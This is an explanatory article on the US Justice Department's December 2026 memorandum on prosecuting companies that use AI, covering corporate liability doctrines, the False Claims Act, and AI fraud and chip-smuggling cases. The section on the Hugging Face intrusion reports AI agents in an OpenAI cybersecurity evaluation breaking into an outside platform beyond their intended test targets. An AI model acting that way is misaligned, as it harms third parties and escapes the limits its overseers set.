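# The US Justice Department's December 2026 guidance on corporate use of AI

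## What the Justice Department issued and how it charges companies

On December 3, 2026, Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, sent federal prosecutors a nine-page memorandum on how to judge companies that develop, deploy or use AI. It covers compliance programs, which are the policies, staff, training, monitoring and discipline a company uses to try to prevent and detect breaches of law. Prosecutors have long looked at these programs before deciding whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle. The memorandum gives them questions to ask when a company has handed some of its work to AI.

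Blanche wrote that the memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It does not require companies to adopt any particular technology, testing method, way of keeping records or compliance structure. Blanche also wrote that the department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI.

Blanche addressed the memorandum to all component heads and US attorneys, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). Components are the department's divisions and agencies, and US attorneys are the chief federal prosecutors for each part of the country. Together, these officials supervise nearly everyone who can bring a federal criminal case against a company.

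In its press release, the Department of Justice (2026) referred to companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI, and few large American companies do none of the three. A laboratory that trains a language model develops AI, a software firm that sells a customer-service chatbot built on that model deploys it, and a hospital that schedules its nurses with an AI tool uses it.

Three officials explained the guidance's purpose in that release. Blanche spoke mainly about crime, warning that AI can create "new ways in which criminal conduct can occur". Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, said the guidance should encourage companies "to safely adopt Super Intelligence" and let them predict how prosecutors will assess them. Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general, said the public is better protected when companies "scope agent authority,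 monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, without a person approving each step.

Political pressure helps explain the mixture. Smalley notes that the Trump administration's reluctance to regulate AI has drawn criticism from the public and from some Republicans in Congress. The memorandum let Blanche promise prosecutions without proposing a new rule.

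### The name "Super Intelligence"

The memorandum's official subject is "Super Intelligence", or SI. Writers on AI have generally used that term for a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, but the federal government now uses it for AI of any kind. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official communications, as far as the law permits. Trump said the new terms better reflect the technology's potential (Goudsward, 2026, *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’ under Trump order*). A week later, Trent McCotter, the acting deputy attorney general, told Justice Department staff to make the switch in public communications and policy documents, and in court filings "when appropriate".

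An executive order cannot rewrite an act of Congress, so the statutes still use the term "artificial intelligence." Robinson reports that Blanche, in a footnote, ties SI to the systems that one of these statutes, 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), already counts as AI, and to the new abilities those systems are quickly gaining. The statute defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people have set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments.

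The definition covers a lot of ordinary software. A bank's filter for detecting stolen cards meets every element of it, though banks already had such filters in the 1990s. The bank sets the objective, the software predicts from past transactions how likely a purchase is to be fraudulent, and a high enough score blocks the payment. A supermarket's ordering system also fits if it forecasts how much milk each branch will sell and sends the order to the dairy.

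A second sentence in the statute describes AI systems as building models from their inputs by automated analysis and using those models to work out options, so a payroll spreadsheet that multiplies hours by an hourly rate probably falls outside the definition. But the statute's plain words do cover many ordinary business tools as well as the most advanced models, as Robinson reads them.

The footnote gives no support for excluding a warehouse forecasting tool from SI. Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance programs* (2026) describes SI as the department's term for "advanced AI", so a manager who read only that might conclude that prosecutors have no interest in such a tool.

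### The Super Intelligence Task Force

Blanche issued the memorandum in coordination with the department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which Woodward and Weiss lead. The department had announced the task force four weeks earlier, on November 5, 2026. According to the announcement, carried in J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force targets foreign states and the groups they sponsor, transnational criminal organizations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct.

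Most of that list concerns deliberate misuse. In the same announcement, Weiss added a responsibility to "ensure companies exercise vigorous internal controls so that SI technology behaves as intended". This extends to companies that mean no harm but have lost track of what their software does. The December memorandum addresses the same concern.

The task force coordinates both civil and criminal enforcement, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. It will also set priorities and write rules for prosecuting AI crimes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*. Under an internal memo that Blanche signed on October 13, the new task force absorbs the AI Litigation Task Force, which the department created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in federal court. So the officials who helped produce guidance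 for companies also direct the lawsuits against states that try to regulate those companies. The department has not disclosed the new task force's staff or budget, so it is hard to judge how many cases the group could handle.

The Justice Department's task force is separate from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, and is the department's main link to it. The White House group makes policy and does not prosecute. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names its heads as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection and competition agency. Its members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal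 government's responsibility for it, so the report is due in early February 2027 if the count runs from the announcement.

### Why prosecutors have a choice

The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes, sues on the federal government's behalf and defends the government when others sue it. The FBI, which is part of the department, does much of the investigating. A regulator such as the Securities and Exchange Commission writes rules for an industry and inspects firms for compliance. Prosecutors, by contrast, usually get involved after something has gone wrong, and assess whether someone broke a law that Congress had already passed. The states have their own criminal laws and prosecutors, and Blanche's memorandum does not bind those prosecutors.

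American prosecutors can charge a company as well as its employees. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee committed in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee broke company policy. A business with fifty thousand employees could hardly avoid legal exposure under this rule. Whether prosecutors charge a company depends largely on their judgment.

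Courts rarely interfere with a prosecutor's decision about whether to bring charges. A judge will not order a prosecutor to bring a case, and will seldom dismiss one because the prosecutor should have been more lenient. The exceptions are narrow, such as when a charge punishes the defendant for exercising a constitutional right.

Prosecutors also show restraint because of the damage a charge can do. In 2002 the department indicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, for obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. A jury convicted the firm, which gave up auditing public companies and shed nearly all its staff. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Companies that depend on government contracts, licenses or bank credit may not survive long enough to be acquitted, so most of them negotiate.

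The Justice Manual, the department's internal rulebook, sets out principles to guide these decisions. Prosecutors weigh the seriousness of the offense, how widespread it was in the company, and the company's past record. They also consider whether the company reported the matter, cooperated and repaired the damage, and whether charges against individuals or a civil penalty would be enough. They assess the company's compliance program both as it was at the time of the offense and as it is when they decide on charges, so a company can benefit from improving a poor program after the offense.

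The manual assigns no weights to these factors, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. A company with an excellent program may still face charges if the crime was serious enough or its senior managers took part.

Because this discretion is so wide, it matters who holds it. Durkin Richer (2026), in *Blanche seeks to rally a depleted Justice Department workforce in first speech*, reports that the Senate confirmed Blanche, formerly Trump's criminal defense lawyer, by a very narrow margin in August 2026, with two Republicans opposed over what they described as the politicization of the department. Blanche promised staff to uphold the law "without fear or favor", but mass firings and resignations had already reduced their numbers. Woodward's promise of predictability depends on the department having enough prosecutors and on their asking every company the same questions.

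### How a corporate case can end

A federal criminal investigation of a company usually ends in one of four ways. The numbers below come from Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*, in which the law firm counted outcomes in public records.

| Outcome | What happens | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declination | Prosecutors decide not to charge the company, though it may have to give up its profits from the offense | 5 |
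| Non-prosecution agreement | Prosecutors file no charges as long as the company keeps to a written agreement | 5 |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors file charges and drop them later if the company meets set conditions | 3 |
| Guilty plea | The company admits the crime, and a judge convicts and sentences it | 21 |

Guilty pleas made up 21 of the 34 cases, or 62%. That share overstates the risk of a guilty plea for a company under investigation, because prosecutors can close a case without announcing it, leaving little public record. Paul, Weiss saw signs that criminal enforcement against companies slowed that year.

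A compliance program can affect the result at each stage. It helps most early, because a company cannot report an offense it has not found. Suppose two suppliers use an AI agent to prepare invoices for a federal agency, and a sales manager at each tells the agent to bill for goods the company never shipped. The first supplier compares a sample of invoices with its shipping records every week. It finds the fraud within a month, reports it, dismisses the manager and repays the money. The second makes no such checks, and prosecutors hear of the fraud two years later from a former employee. The managers committed the same crime, but the first supplier has a fair claim to a declination, while the second, accountable for two years of losses, will probably be negotiating a deferred prosecution agreement or a guilty plea.

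If a company is sentenced, its compliance program can lower the fine under a formula in the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges must consult but need not follow. The formula starts with a base fine, usually based on the gain or loss from the crime, and then assigns the company a culpability score. The score starts at 5 and rises with factors such as the involvement of senior managers in a large organization. It falls by 3 if the company had an effective compliance program, and further if the company reported the crime, cooperated or accepted responsibility.

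The score sets the minimum and maximum fine as multiples of the base fine. At a score of 5, the range is 1 to 2 times the base, and at a score of 2, it is 0.4 to 0.8 times. If the base fine is $10 million and nothing else changes the score, an effective program would lower the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. Few convicted companies get this reduction. A company loses it if it unreasonably delays reporting an offense it knows about, and companies whose programs work well rarely reach sentencing.

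Prosecutors may also require the company to pay for an outside monitor, often a lawyer, who reports to the department and spends months or years checking whether the company is keeping its promises. A company that has already fixed its compliance program by the time it settles has a good argument that it doesn't need one. A monitor is particularly unwelcome to a business that runs on AI, since the monitor might want to see how its systems work and what they have been doing.

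### The policies that the memorandum joins

Blanche's memorandum supplements two existing documents. Section 9-28.800 of the Justice Manual covers compliance programs within the department's principles on charging companies. The Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs is a list of questions for judging a program in detail. The Criminal Division, which handles many of the largest corporate cases, issues the Evaluation and has included questions on AI in it since September 2024. The new memorandum goes to prosecutors across the department.

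A separate policy governs what a company gains by coming forward. On March 10, 2026, the department published what it called its "first-ever" department-wide policy on corporate enforcement and voluntary self-disclosure (Paul, Weiss, *DOJ Releases “First-Ever” Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026). Until then, different offices had followed different policies. According to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, Blanche, then deputy attorney general, named several problems when he announced the plan in December 2025. He said companies could not tell which policy applied when a disclosure concerned more than one office, and results seemed to vary with the office that handled the case. He also said investigations took too long and the department had used monitors too often.

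The first of those problems would have been severe with AI. A single faulty AI agent could overcharge a government program, mislead investors and ship goods to a country under sanctions, and each violation would interest a different set of prosecutors.

Under the March policy, a company must do more than confess to earn leniency. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that prosecutors also consider how quickly and fully the company cooperated, whether it gave them information about the individuals responsible, whether it disciplined or removed those people, and how much it improved its compliance program. These factors affect how much the penalty is reduced and whether the company needs a monitor. In an AI case, a company would therefore have to say which people configured, approved or ignored the system, rather than just blame the software.

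The March policy replaced a May 2025 policy that applied only to the Criminal Division. The earlier policy already specified when self-disclosure would lead to a declination. It also offered a non-prosecution agreement to most companies whose disclosure narrowly missed the requirements, according to Benesch's *Compliance and Self-Disclosure of Misconduct Must be Top Priorities for Corporate Organizations* (2025).

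The department has since gained a Fraud Division, with more than 150 prosecutors transferred from the Criminal Division. *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves And What It Doesnt* (Day, Feagles and Vrestona, 2026) traces the division's mandate to a rule of August 18, 2026. The division mainly handles fraud against taxpayer dollars and taxpayer-funded programs, though catchall provisions in the rule allow it to take on more. A company whose AI system prepares claims on a government health program could well have to deal with this division.

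The move could have made enforcement uneven again, because the new office might have followed its own policies. In October 2026, MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reported on a policy memo meant to settle the matter. Under the memo, Fraud Division prosecutors should follow the department's broader corporate enforcement policies when they investigate a company. Priorities can still differ by type of case. According to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*, prosecutors considering corporate fraud charges "must place great weight" on a new list of factors, including whether the case involves government programs, threats to national security or immigration offenses.

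### The principles in the memorandum

Blanche built the memorandum around six principles. The first five, as Robinson reports them, are these:

1. Using AI does not change the elements of an offense, so unexpected behavior by a system is not in itself a crime by the company, and delegating a task to AI is no shield.
2. Prosecutors may find a company's controls deficient without thereby proving guilt under most statutes, and misconduct alone does not prove that a program was ineffective.
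3. The Justice Manual's three standing questions apply to AI as to anything else: whether the program is well designed, whether it has adequate resources and authority, and whether it works in practice.
4. Where a company has delegated work to AI, prosecutors should examine what it permitted, who was responsible for oversight, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks.
5. Prosecutors should test whether the company's records allow a reliable account of what people and AI systems did.

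Blanche also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence informative for prosecutors. Six AI companies signed this voluntary agreement in September 2026. The task force may revise the memorandum as the technology changes and new kinds of cases appear.

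## When an AI system's act makes a company liable

Most federal crimes require both a forbidden act and a mental state, which is the knowledge or intention the offense requires. Someone who takes another customer's umbrella from a restaurant by mistake has not stolen it, because theft requires an intention to take what belongs to someone else. An AI system can easily perform a forbidden act, such as sending a false invoice or shipping goods to a country under sanctions. But prosecutors cannot charge software, and to charge the company that runs it, they usually have to prove what somebody there knew or intended.

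Blanche's first principle is that using AI does not change the elements of an offense, which are the facts prosecutors must prove. A fraud statute that requires an intention to deceive still requires it when a company uses an AI agent, so a mistake by the agent is not enough to prove fraud. A manager who tells an agent to send false bills is as guilty as one who sends them personally.

The department took much the same position under the previous administration, stressing in a summary of its work on AI that discrimination using AI is still discrimination. That summary only warned companies, whereas Blanche also reassures them about accidents.

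How much knowledge prosecutors must prove depends on the offense. Most ordinary criminal statutes require that the defendant acted knowingly, according to *Artificial Guilt*, Just Security's guide for lawyers on crimes involving generative AI. A defendant acts knowingly if they are aware of the facts, even if they don't know the conduct is illegal. Some statutes, including those on export controls, can require willfulness, which means the defendant also knew the conduct was unlawful. If an AI agent sold restricted computer chips abroad, prosecutors might therefore need to find a person who knew about the sale and knew it was illegal.

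### How a company acquires a guilty mind

A company has no mind, so courts treat its employees' state of mind as the company's. In federal criminal law, the rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). For most of 1904, the railroad's published price for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed to refund 5 cents of that to one Detroit dealer after each shipment so that the dealer would not send the sugar by water. The Elkins Act of 1903 banned such rebates. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, and the court fined the railroad $108,000 and the manager $6,000.

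The justices rejected the railroad's objection that its directors and shareholders had never authorized a crime and that the fine would punish innocent shareholders. Courts already made companies pay damages for wrongs that employees committed on the job and for the company's benefit, and the justices went "only a step farther" by applying the idea to crime. Because the managers had authority to set freight rates, the Court charged the railroad with their "knowledge and purposes". It also reasoned that the government had been unable to stop rebates by punishing individuals while the railroads kept the business.

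The Elkins Act expressly attributed employees' acts to the railroad. Lower courts have since applied the rule to crimes under statutes with no such clause, and to employees who disobeyed orders. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' antitrust conviction after a purchasing agent joined a boycott of suppliers, although the agent's managers had forbidden it.

AI makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose a railroad today let an AI agent set its freight rates, and the agent began offering secret refunds so that sugar would travel by rail instead of by ship. The railroad would have delegated the same authority and gained the same business, but a court would find no employee whose knowledge and purposes it could attribute to the company.

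Just Security expects courts to increasingly hold companies criminally liable for the acts of AI agents, by asking whether the agent acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit. That would be a considerable change, because Blanche's principle depends on whether responsible personnel had the required mental state. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which judges often follow, also treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

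The guide's main example is a Canadian civil case from 2024. A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible after the chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. It found negligent misrepresentation, which requires only carelessness, so the case is of little help to a prosecutor who has to prove intent.

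### Adding up what employees know

In a large company, several employees may each know some of the relevant facts while none knows enough to be guilty. Prosecutors have sometimes relied on a theory called collective knowledge, which attributes the employees' combined knowledge to the company. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England.

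On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough cashed several checks at once at the same bank branch. Each check was for less than $10,000, but the total each time was more than $10,000, and banks had to report cash transactions above that amount. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena in 1985.

The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew everything its employees knew through their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and colleagues knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but did not convict McDonough or two former head tellers. The bank argued on appeal that the instruction let jurors convict it for poor internal communications. The First Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work and should not escape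 liability by doing so.

The collective knowledge theory remains disputed. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, threw out a False Claims Act verdict against Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor, because the jury instructions had allowed collective knowledge to prove the company's mental state. The *Bank of New England* ruling also used the theory only to establish that the bank knew the rule. Prosecutors still had to prove that the bank broke the rule willfully, which required jurors to find either a willful employee or "flagrant organizational indifference". The jurors had evidence of both. A teller testified that a head teller had once chosen not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer", and staff suspected that he was a bookmaker.

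Even in its broad form, the theory combines only what people know. If a receptionist knows that a patient canceled and a billing clerk knows that an AI agent billed for the visit, a court that accepts the theory could say the company knew the bill was false. If the cancellation is recorded only in a log that nobody has read, the court couldn't use the theory this way, because no person knew about the cancellation.

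### Choosing not to know

An unread log can still matter if someone left it unread to avoid learning what it contained. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, the law can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it. The Supreme Court set out the test for willful blindness in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*.

SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a model sold overseas, where products usually carry no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer whether it was free to sell its own fryer, without mentioning that it had copied SEB's. The Court could think of no motive for this omission except to prepare an excuse.

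The Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. This test is stricter than recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. Negligence requires only that the defendant should have known of the risk. The Court rejected the lower court's looser standard of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, but found that Pentalpha's conduct met the stricter one.

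Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it. He pointed out that a person can think something is probably true and still conclude that it is not. He also objected that the majority seemed to endorse the doctrine for all federal crimes involving knowledge, in a civil case where the Court had not heard from criminal defense lawyers. By then, nearly every federal appeals court had accepted the doctrine in criminal cases.

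For a company using AI, liability can depend largely on whether someone deliberately avoided learning the truth. A manager who suspects that an agent is deceiving customers and switches off its logging has clearly done so. Never getting around to opening the logs probably doesn't qualify, although the *Global-Tech* ruling shows that keeping quiet can sometimes count as deliberate avoidance.

### What weak controls prove

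Under Blanche's second principle, as Robinson quotes it, prosecutors can fault a company's controls without "necessarily establishing mental state or other elements of an offense under most statutes". A company that never tested its AI agent may have been careless, but most crimes require more than carelessness.

The words "necessarily" and "most" limit that assurance. Weak controls can still be evidence of a guilty mind. In the Bank of New England trial, the judge told jurors deciding whether the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to consider how it had informed employees of the law, checked their compliance and carried out its own policies. A prosecutor could ask a jury to consider an AI system's neglected controls in the same way.

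Under the same principle, prosecutors may give a company credit for a program that paid appropriate attention to AI "even if it fails to prevent misconduct", according to the memorandum as quoted by Smalley. Blanche added that detecting a problem in time to repair the damage and report it "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively". But this credit is not a defense in court if an employee has committed a crime on the company's behalf.

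The memorandum notes limited exceptions to the rule about weak controls, including the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The Act requires banks to maintain a program with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Willfully failing to maintain such a program is a crime, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the bank knowingly helped any particular criminal. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to charges that included conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate program. Its automated system had left 92% of transaction volume unmonitored over about six years.

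A bank that uses AI to look for suspicious payments makes the AI part of the program the law requires. If the software misses whole categories of payments and executives knowingly leave it that way, they may already have committed the offense.

Regulators can also act without proving a crime. In October 2026 the Treasury Department announced $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America for weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering controls and for alleged sanctions violations (Appel, 2026, *BoA pays $1.21B for AML lapses and alleged sanctions violations*). According to Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance*, the case made compliance officers more aware of the dangers of monitoring transactions by machine without proper oversight and in-house investigators with real authority.

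### The False Claims Act

In another footnote, Blanche reminds prosecutors that the department has tools beyond criminal law, citing the False Claims Act's provision on civil lawsuits. The act covers false requests for federal money. The government or a private whistleblower can sue under it, and a whistleblower who sues receives a share of anything recovered.

A company is liable under the act only if it acted "knowingly", but the act defines that word to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government need not prove that the company intended to defraud. Because the case is civil, the government only has to show that its account is more likely true than not, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, which in 2025 was between $14,308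 and $28,619.

Those penalties could ruin a business that uses AI to send large numbers of small bills. Suppose a chain of physical therapy clinics uses an AI agent to bill Medicare, the federal health program that mainly serves older people. The agent reads the appointment calendar and mistakes canceled sessions for completed ones. Over six months it sends 2,000 false claims for $100 each, and Medicare loses $200,000. Triple damages would be $600,000, and the minimum penalties at the 2025 rate would add $28.6 million. A court might reduce that sum as an unconstitutionally excessive fine.

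Whether the chain owes any of this, or has committed a crime, depends on what its managers knew.

**No one at the company knew about the error.** The company tested the agent before using it and checked samples of its claims, but the samples happened to miss the error. The company committed no crime, because health care fraud must be knowing and willful and no employee acted that way. It probably owes nothing under the False Claims Act either. It must still repay the $200,000, generally within 60 days of identifying the overpayment, though it can get more time to investigate. Knowingly keeping the money would violate the act.

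The civil result could change if the company had deployed the agent without testing it. The government would then argue that the company recklessly disregarded the truth, even though no manager knew of a false bill. In a 2023 case about pharmacies' drug prices, the Supreme Court ruled that reckless disregard covers defendants who are conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that their claims are false. It left open whether the False Claims Act also covers defendants who miss a risk that should have been obvious.

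Three months in, a billing clerk sends the operations director a list of 40 canceled sessions that the agent has billed. The director reads it, sees that revenue is up and leaves the agent running. From then on the director knows that the company is sending false bills, and a jury could infer an intention to defraud. The director was acting within the scope of the job and partly for the company's benefit, so the company is criminally liable too. It also faces triple damages and penalties for the claims sent after the warning.

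A vaguer warning might support only the civil case. If the clerk had written that the month's claims looked high, the director would have known of a risk but not of a fraud. Ignoring the message could count as reckless disregard, but the criminal law requires more than that.

**They chose not to read the logs.** The agent's log shows the status of each appointment beside the claim, so anyone who opened it would see the error. Patients have been complaining about charges for sessions they canceled. The director concludes that the agent is probably billing for them and cancels the weekly log review so that nobody can confirm it. That is willful blindness, and it has the same criminal and civil results as ignoring the clerk's list. If the director suspected nothing and was just too busy to open the logs, there would be no crime. The civil case would depend on whether leaving them unread for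 six months was reckless or only careless.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a person had done this on purpose, it would have been a straightforward case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it.

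Prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended that access. Intending to run the evaluation would not be enough if the staff meant the agents to attack only practice targets. The agents' persistence or skill in pursuing the intrusion would not matter, because the intent must be a person's.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed computers at universities and military sites. He had designed it to enter other people's computers but had not meant to cause the damage. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors needed to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access. Engineers who meant their agents to stay inside a test environment lacked that intention, however badly they built the environment.

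The answer would be different if staff had noticed the agents inside Hugging Face's systems and told the agents to continue. Those employees would have intended the access from then on, and the company could be guilty through them. Willful blindness would be harder to use, because it substitutes for knowledge and this offense requires intention. The act punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally gained unauthorized access first.

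A civil negligence claim does not require such intent, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the intrusion alleges inadequate safeguards. So under Blanche's first principle, the intrusion would probably be a matter for civil law if nobody at the company intended or approved it.

### Whether the rules leave a gap

Some lawyers and scholars think this result exposes a flaw in criminal law. Just Security describes an "accountability gap" in which an AI system causes real harm but there is no obvious person to punish. Two past cases in its guide suggest the gap may be wide. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. They argued that executives had known of the design flaw and put savings ahead of safety, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors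 found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show.

Developers are even further removed from crimes their customers commit. Aiding a crime generally requires intending to help it succeed. In 2014 the Justice Department charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs, alleging that it kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge doubted that they could prove the company's knowledge and intent. By contrast, executives of Backpage, a classified ads site, were convicted or pleaded guilty after staff edited prostitution ads to disguise them. Just Security concludes that an AI provider offering the same general-purpose tool to everyone faces little legal risk unless it shapes the tool to help criminals.

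Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has made some of the best-known proposals for closing the gap. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) argues that courts should sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems. The idea comes from a philosophical theory that a person's mind can include outside aids, such as a notebook used for remembering. *Employed Algorithms* (2023) proposes that a company should answer for an algorithm as it would for a human employee if the company substantially controls and benefits from the algorithm. Diamantis warns that companies can otherwise reduce their liability by replacing staff with software.

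Either proposal would change the result for the physical therapy chain whose managers knew nothing. Under one, the company would arguably have known that the bills were false, because its server held the record of each canceled session. This could discourage good record-keeping, since a company that logged more would "know" more. The employment model avoids that problem, but a court would have to decide whether the agent meant to deceive Medicare or had misread a calendar, and it is unclear what evidence could settle the question.

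Other scholars object to finding a company guilty based on anyone else's state of mind. Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, calls the 1909 decision a serious mistake and argues for abandoning corporate criminal liability, because punishing one party for another's crime conflicts with the ethical basis of criminal law. The essay predates Diamantis's proposals, but the objection applies to them with more force, because the railroad had guilty managers and an AI system's act may involve no guilty person.

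In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch accept that some harms caused by AI may not be traceable to a guilty person, and they even consider convicting the AI system. But they conclude that modest changes to the criminal law governing people, together with wider civil liability, would achieve most of the benefits of convicting AI systems, with fewer drawbacks.

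This answer seems the most persuasive for ordinary accidents. The False Claims Act already covers reckless companies, and the therapy chain that tested its agent, checked its claims and repaid the money did nothing that obviously deserves punishment. Diamantis's argument is stronger where a company profits from an agent's repeated misconduct and no civil law applies to that misconduct. Blanche could not have closed that gap in a memorandum, because only Congress can create a federal crime.

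## Existing laws the department has applied to AI

According to the memorandum, which Smalley quotes, AI falls under "long-standing, pre-existing legal obligations". Federal lawyers have used statutes that don't mention AI, such as the main antitrust law from 1890 and the wire fraud statute from 1952. In the cases below, most from 2025 and 2026, someone lied about AI, smuggled it, or used it as a tool.

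### Lying about AI

Nate was a startup whose app offered to buy things for people from online shops. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed the purchases. He raised more than $40 million from venture capital firms between 2019 and 2022, according to Investment Executive's *Startup CEO charged in AI washing case*. Prosecutors say that workers in the Philippines and Romania (Fortune, 2025) handled the orders. They put the app's actual automation rate at "effectively zero", according to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*.

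In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced the indictment of Saniger, a tech CEO, on charges of defrauding investors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, which covers fraud committed by electronic communication.

Both offenses require an intention to deceive and a falsehood important enough to affect the victim's decision. The claim about AI mattered because it implied that costs would barely rise as orders grew, whereas a call center would need more staff. Customers could not easily tell whether software or a person had placed their order, since the parcel arrived either way.

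The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a civil case against Saniger at the same time. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) puts the amount raised at over $42 million. The commission can seek repayment and penalties but not prison sentences.

In August 2026 a federal jury in Nevada convicted Brent Kovar, whose company, Profit Connect, took about $24 million from at least 400 investors between late 2017 and mid-2021. Kovar had told them the company used AI software running on powerful computers. Prosecutors described the business as a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money instead of profits (Faridi, 2026, *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty In Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud*).

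Cases like these fit fairly easily into existing law. Kovar's crime would have been much the same if the promised profits had been from a gold mine. Prosecutors have to show what the defendant said about the technology and that it was false, but they don't have to explain how an AI system reaches its decisions.

### Smuggling AI chips

The cases involving the largest sums are about hardware. The Commerce Department requires a license to export the most advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, to China. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it a crime to willfully ship them there without a license.

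In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers for AI. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board and ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, sets out the alleged scheme.

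Liaw and Chang arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. The buyer had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025 alone.

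Super Micro's compliance staff made visits to check where the servers had gone. The defendants allegedly prepared for the visits by filling warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which looked real but didn't work. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial number stickers, then moved them onto the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Because the crime requires willfulness, footage like this helps prosecutors by suggesting that the defendants knew the exports were unlawful.

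Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

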